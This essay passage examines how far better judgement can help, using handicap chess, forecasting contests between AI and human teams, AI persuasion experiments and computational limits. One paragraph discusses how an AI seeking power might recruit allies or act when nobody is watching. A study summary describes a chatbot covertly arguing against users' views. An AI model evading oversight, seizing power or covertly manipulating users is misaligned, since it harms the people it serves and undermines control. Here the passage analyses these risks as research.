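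| Missing piece | titotal against Stockfish | Rating needed to break even with Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | lost every game | 3,200 |
| Rook | about 1 win in 50 games | 3,050 |
| Two bishops | 2 wins in 4 games | no estimate |
| Queen | 9 wins in 10 games | 2,550 |

With an extra queen, titotal tried to avoid large mistakes and exchange pieces whenever he could. By the usual point values, he started with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a 30 per cent advantage. Once each side had lost its bishops and knights, he had 27 points to 18, a 50 per cent advantage, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less than two extra bishops, although it is worth only one point less, because a rook usually stays in its corner until late in the game, and by then he had often lost his lead.

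These samples are small. One win in 50 games is compatible with a true win rate from well under 1 per cent to about 10 per cent, and four games with two extra bishops are too few to show much.

A more serious problem is that Stockfish plays as if its opponent were as good as it is. In the small tree used earlier to explain minimax, move A guarantees a score of 4 and move B only 2, so minimax plays A. But if the opponent replies at random, B averages 5.7 and A only 5.3. Against a weak player, the better move can be one that a strong player would refute. Stockfish doesn't take this into account, so when it is a queen down it tends to delay its defeat instead of setting traps.

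Leela's developers have since built versions for handicap games, including one that trained against a model of strong but fallible human players. The last column of the table gives grandmaster Larry Kaufman's March 2025 estimates for games of five minutes per side plus three seconds per move. They use Lichess blitz ratings, which were 1,200 for titotal and 3,131 for Carlsen. Someone with titotal's rating should therefore lose almost every fast game against this Leela, even with an extra queen. Extra material seemed so powerful against Stockfish mostly because Stockfish failed to exploit human mistakes.

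The limit still exists, but it is much further out. By Kaufman's estimates, a blitz player rated above 2,550 should beat Leela if given an extra queen, and perhaps the five best in the world would win a match if given an extra rook. Slower games would help the human, who would make fewer mistakes. Material is also worth more to people who know how to use it. Kaufman puts an extra knight at about 1,000 rating points for players near master level but only about 50 for an average eight-year-old.

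Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* applies a similar argument to conflicts between people and AI. In chess both sides start with equal resources, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, but an AI that tried to seize power would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. The brilliant physicists who built the atomic bomb needed a government's resources, and the politicians stayed in charge. People could also ask other AI systems for advice, just as anyone can match the chess program Stockfish by using a copy of it.

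However, the comparison with chess is weak because a player can't recruit the opponent's pieces, wait until nobody is watching, or refuse to play. A clever party with few resources would presumably do all of these before any open conflict. Resources limit what judgement can achieve from a given starting point, but better judgement can also help someone gain more of them over time.

### Information that nobody has

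A forecaster with perfect judgement would still need to know the present state of the world, and in some systems small errors in that knowledge grow quickly. Suppose a weather forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 5 degrees. Growing 50-fold takes about 5.6 doublings, so the forecast lasts about 11 days. Instruments a thousand times as accurate would add ten doublings, or 20 days. In the real atmosphere they would add less, because very small errors grow faster than large ones. A forecaster with better judgement could correct faults in the weather model but would still be limited by the measurements available.

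This limits prediction more than it limits control. Nobody could forecast a cyclist's exact path ten minutes ahead, but the cyclist stays on the road by correcting each wobble as it comes.

For yes-or-no questions, we can separate the part of a forecaster's error that better judgement could remove. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the available information implies a probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

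p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Suppose p is 0.7 and the forecaster says 0.6. The expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, and even perfect judgement would only bring it down to 0.21. More information could reduce that remaining 0.21, which is the first part of the formula. If further research were equally likely to move the probability to 0.9 or 0.5, the best expected score would fall to 0.17.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think good human forecasters are already close to this limit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argue that AI can far surpass people at few real-world tasks. They attribute machines' dominance of chess to people's lack of speed, but think speed rarely matters elsewhere. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections,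 particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. In terms of the formula, they think (q − p)² is already almost zero for a good team.

### AI and human forecasters in 2026

The forecasting website Metaculus tests this fairly directly with a contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. On the individual leaderboard, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

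The number of forecasters mattered less than their quality. A team of all 274 AI systems did about 12 points worse than the professionals, while the ten best did about as well as the professionals.

Another comparison, ForecastBench, gives a similar result. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and similar websites. But the institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024 and used statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer AI forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human baseline stayed fixed while AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest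 in the question because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the institute lists the same weakness.

The market questions have a further problem, because forecasters received the current market price with each one. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or artificial, had clearly beaten that price. Copying it would have worked about as well as the best forecasters' predictions. Markets may leave little room for better judgement, or the test may be too noisy to detect it.

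Even so, opinions have shifted quickly. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says they are now close, and notes that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament that August. He works with one of the companies that build these systems.

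The response *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction among those that events have falsified or soon will. That is premature, because they predicted only that AI wouldn't get meaningfully ahead of the best human forecasters, and so far it has only caught up. If people are near the limit, AI systems should level off at about the human standard, and one season with little change can't show whether they have. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* proposes the same test and expects a decisive answer within two years.

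Some evidence suggests that good forecasters could do better. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that leading human and AI forecasters underestimate AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and by September OpenAI's model had a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. One such surprise could be bad luck, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest faulty judgement. However, AI progress may be unusually hard to forecast, and better judgement may improve election forecasts much less.

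Experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI still trailed the best humans on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. AI's clearest advantage so far is its low cost. Astral Codex Ten describes one system that answered a question in five minutes for $8, while a team of superforecasters might take weeks and charge thousands of dollars.

### Persuasion

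Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. No large study has tested exactly that, but AI has beaten trained humans at persuasion more generally.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it in a text chat with a human or an AI, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic. AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

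The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points. It normally wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write replies of human length at human speed.

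Most of the AI's advantage in these chats therefore came from speed and volume. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation when unrestricted and 12 when slowed down. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. This result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed is irrelevant to most tasks, but it fits their view that trained people have little left to gain from better judgement alone. The result applies only to text, and a canvasser on the doorstep has other advantages.

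AI also did better at changing behaviour. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3. This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction, because they had objected in advance to tests like this one, on the grounds that people often give to charity willingly and a small donation costs them little. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again after five to ten months. By then, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

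Outside an experiment, a persuader must also get people to talk about the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 Americans were given a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the topic fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

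Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error. The single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a broader scale of attitudes, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations.

Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the topic, although the researchers had added news stories and suggested questions about the economy to bring it up. That explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If hearing it had been as persuasive as the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 standard deviations, five times the measured effect. The covert arguments were also much weaker: conversations that mentioned basic income contained a median of only 54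 words on it, compared with 212 in the open ones.

The chatbot could have argued more forcefully or more often, but users would have been more likely to notice. Even with this restraint, users rated it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues didn't compare more and less capable chatbots, so a better one might have found more openings or used them better. But it would still have had to work within conversations where users mostly wanted to talk about something else.

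### Long computations and slow experiments

Some problems need a minimum amount of work whatever the method, and sorting is a simple example. A comparison between two items has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. A million items can be in 1,000,000! different orders, so any method that relies on comparisons needs at least 18.5 million of them in the worst case. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than 19 million. No person or AI, however intelligent, can reduce that worst case by more than about 2.5 per cent without using information other than comparisons.

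For harder problems, mathematicians usually can't prove that a limit exists. The best-known open question is whether P equals NP. P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which some method can check a proposed solution that quickly. 3-SAT is in NP because a method can quickly check whether a given setting of the variables satisfies every clause. If P and NP differ, no method can solve every 3-SAT problem in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of its size. Most researchers expect this, but the faster 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 showed that a widely assumed limit can be false.

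A few of these limits have been proved. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that the worst-case time needed to work out who wins from a given chess position grows exponentially with the size of the board. Better judgement may still help, because such proofs don't rule out quick methods for most of the positions that players reach.

Experiments also set a minimum time for research. Understanding AI argues that living things and societies are too complex for anyone to predict fully, so even the cleverest researcher has to try things out and wait. The article gives no measurements, but Amdahl's law shows how waiting limits the time that faster thinking can save. If a ten-year project includes two years of thinking and eight years of waiting for results, instant thinking would shorten it only to eight years.

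Better judgement can also reduce the number of experiments. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials gets approval. A researcher who could raise that to one in two would need two candidates per success instead of ten, which would save a lot of money and years of failed trials. But if doctors need to know whether a treatment prevents relapse for five years, the successful trial still takes five years. A blood test that predicts relapse could shorten later trials, but researchers would first have to follow patients long enough to check its predictions.
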